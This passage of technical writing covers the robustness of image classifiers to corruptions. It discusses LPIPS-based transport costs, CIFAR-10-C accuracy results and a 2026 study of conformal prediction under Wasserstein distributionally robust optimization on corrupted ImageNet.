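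A different transport cost could place harmless corruptions closer to the clean image and harmful ones farther away. At the highest severity, the LPIPS distance is 0.13 for brightness and 0.36 for Gaussian noise, which also harms an ERM network more. Kireev and colleagues trained against an approximation of this distance by perturbing the outputs of several layers as well as the pixels. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose to 84.1%, only 0.7 points above Euclidean training, and accuracy on fog and contrast fell slightly.

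Larger uncertainty sets make predictions less specific even when the classifier stays the same. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) studies methods that return a set of candidate labels and guarantee how often the set contains the true one. The methods are calibrated on clean ImageNet images and tested on corrupted ones. The most robust method kept its guarantee at severities 1 and 2 for all three corruptions tested, but every method deteriorated as severity rose. The median number of candidate labels grew steeply with the Wasserstein radius, so a radius large enough for severe corruption may produce too many labels to be useful.
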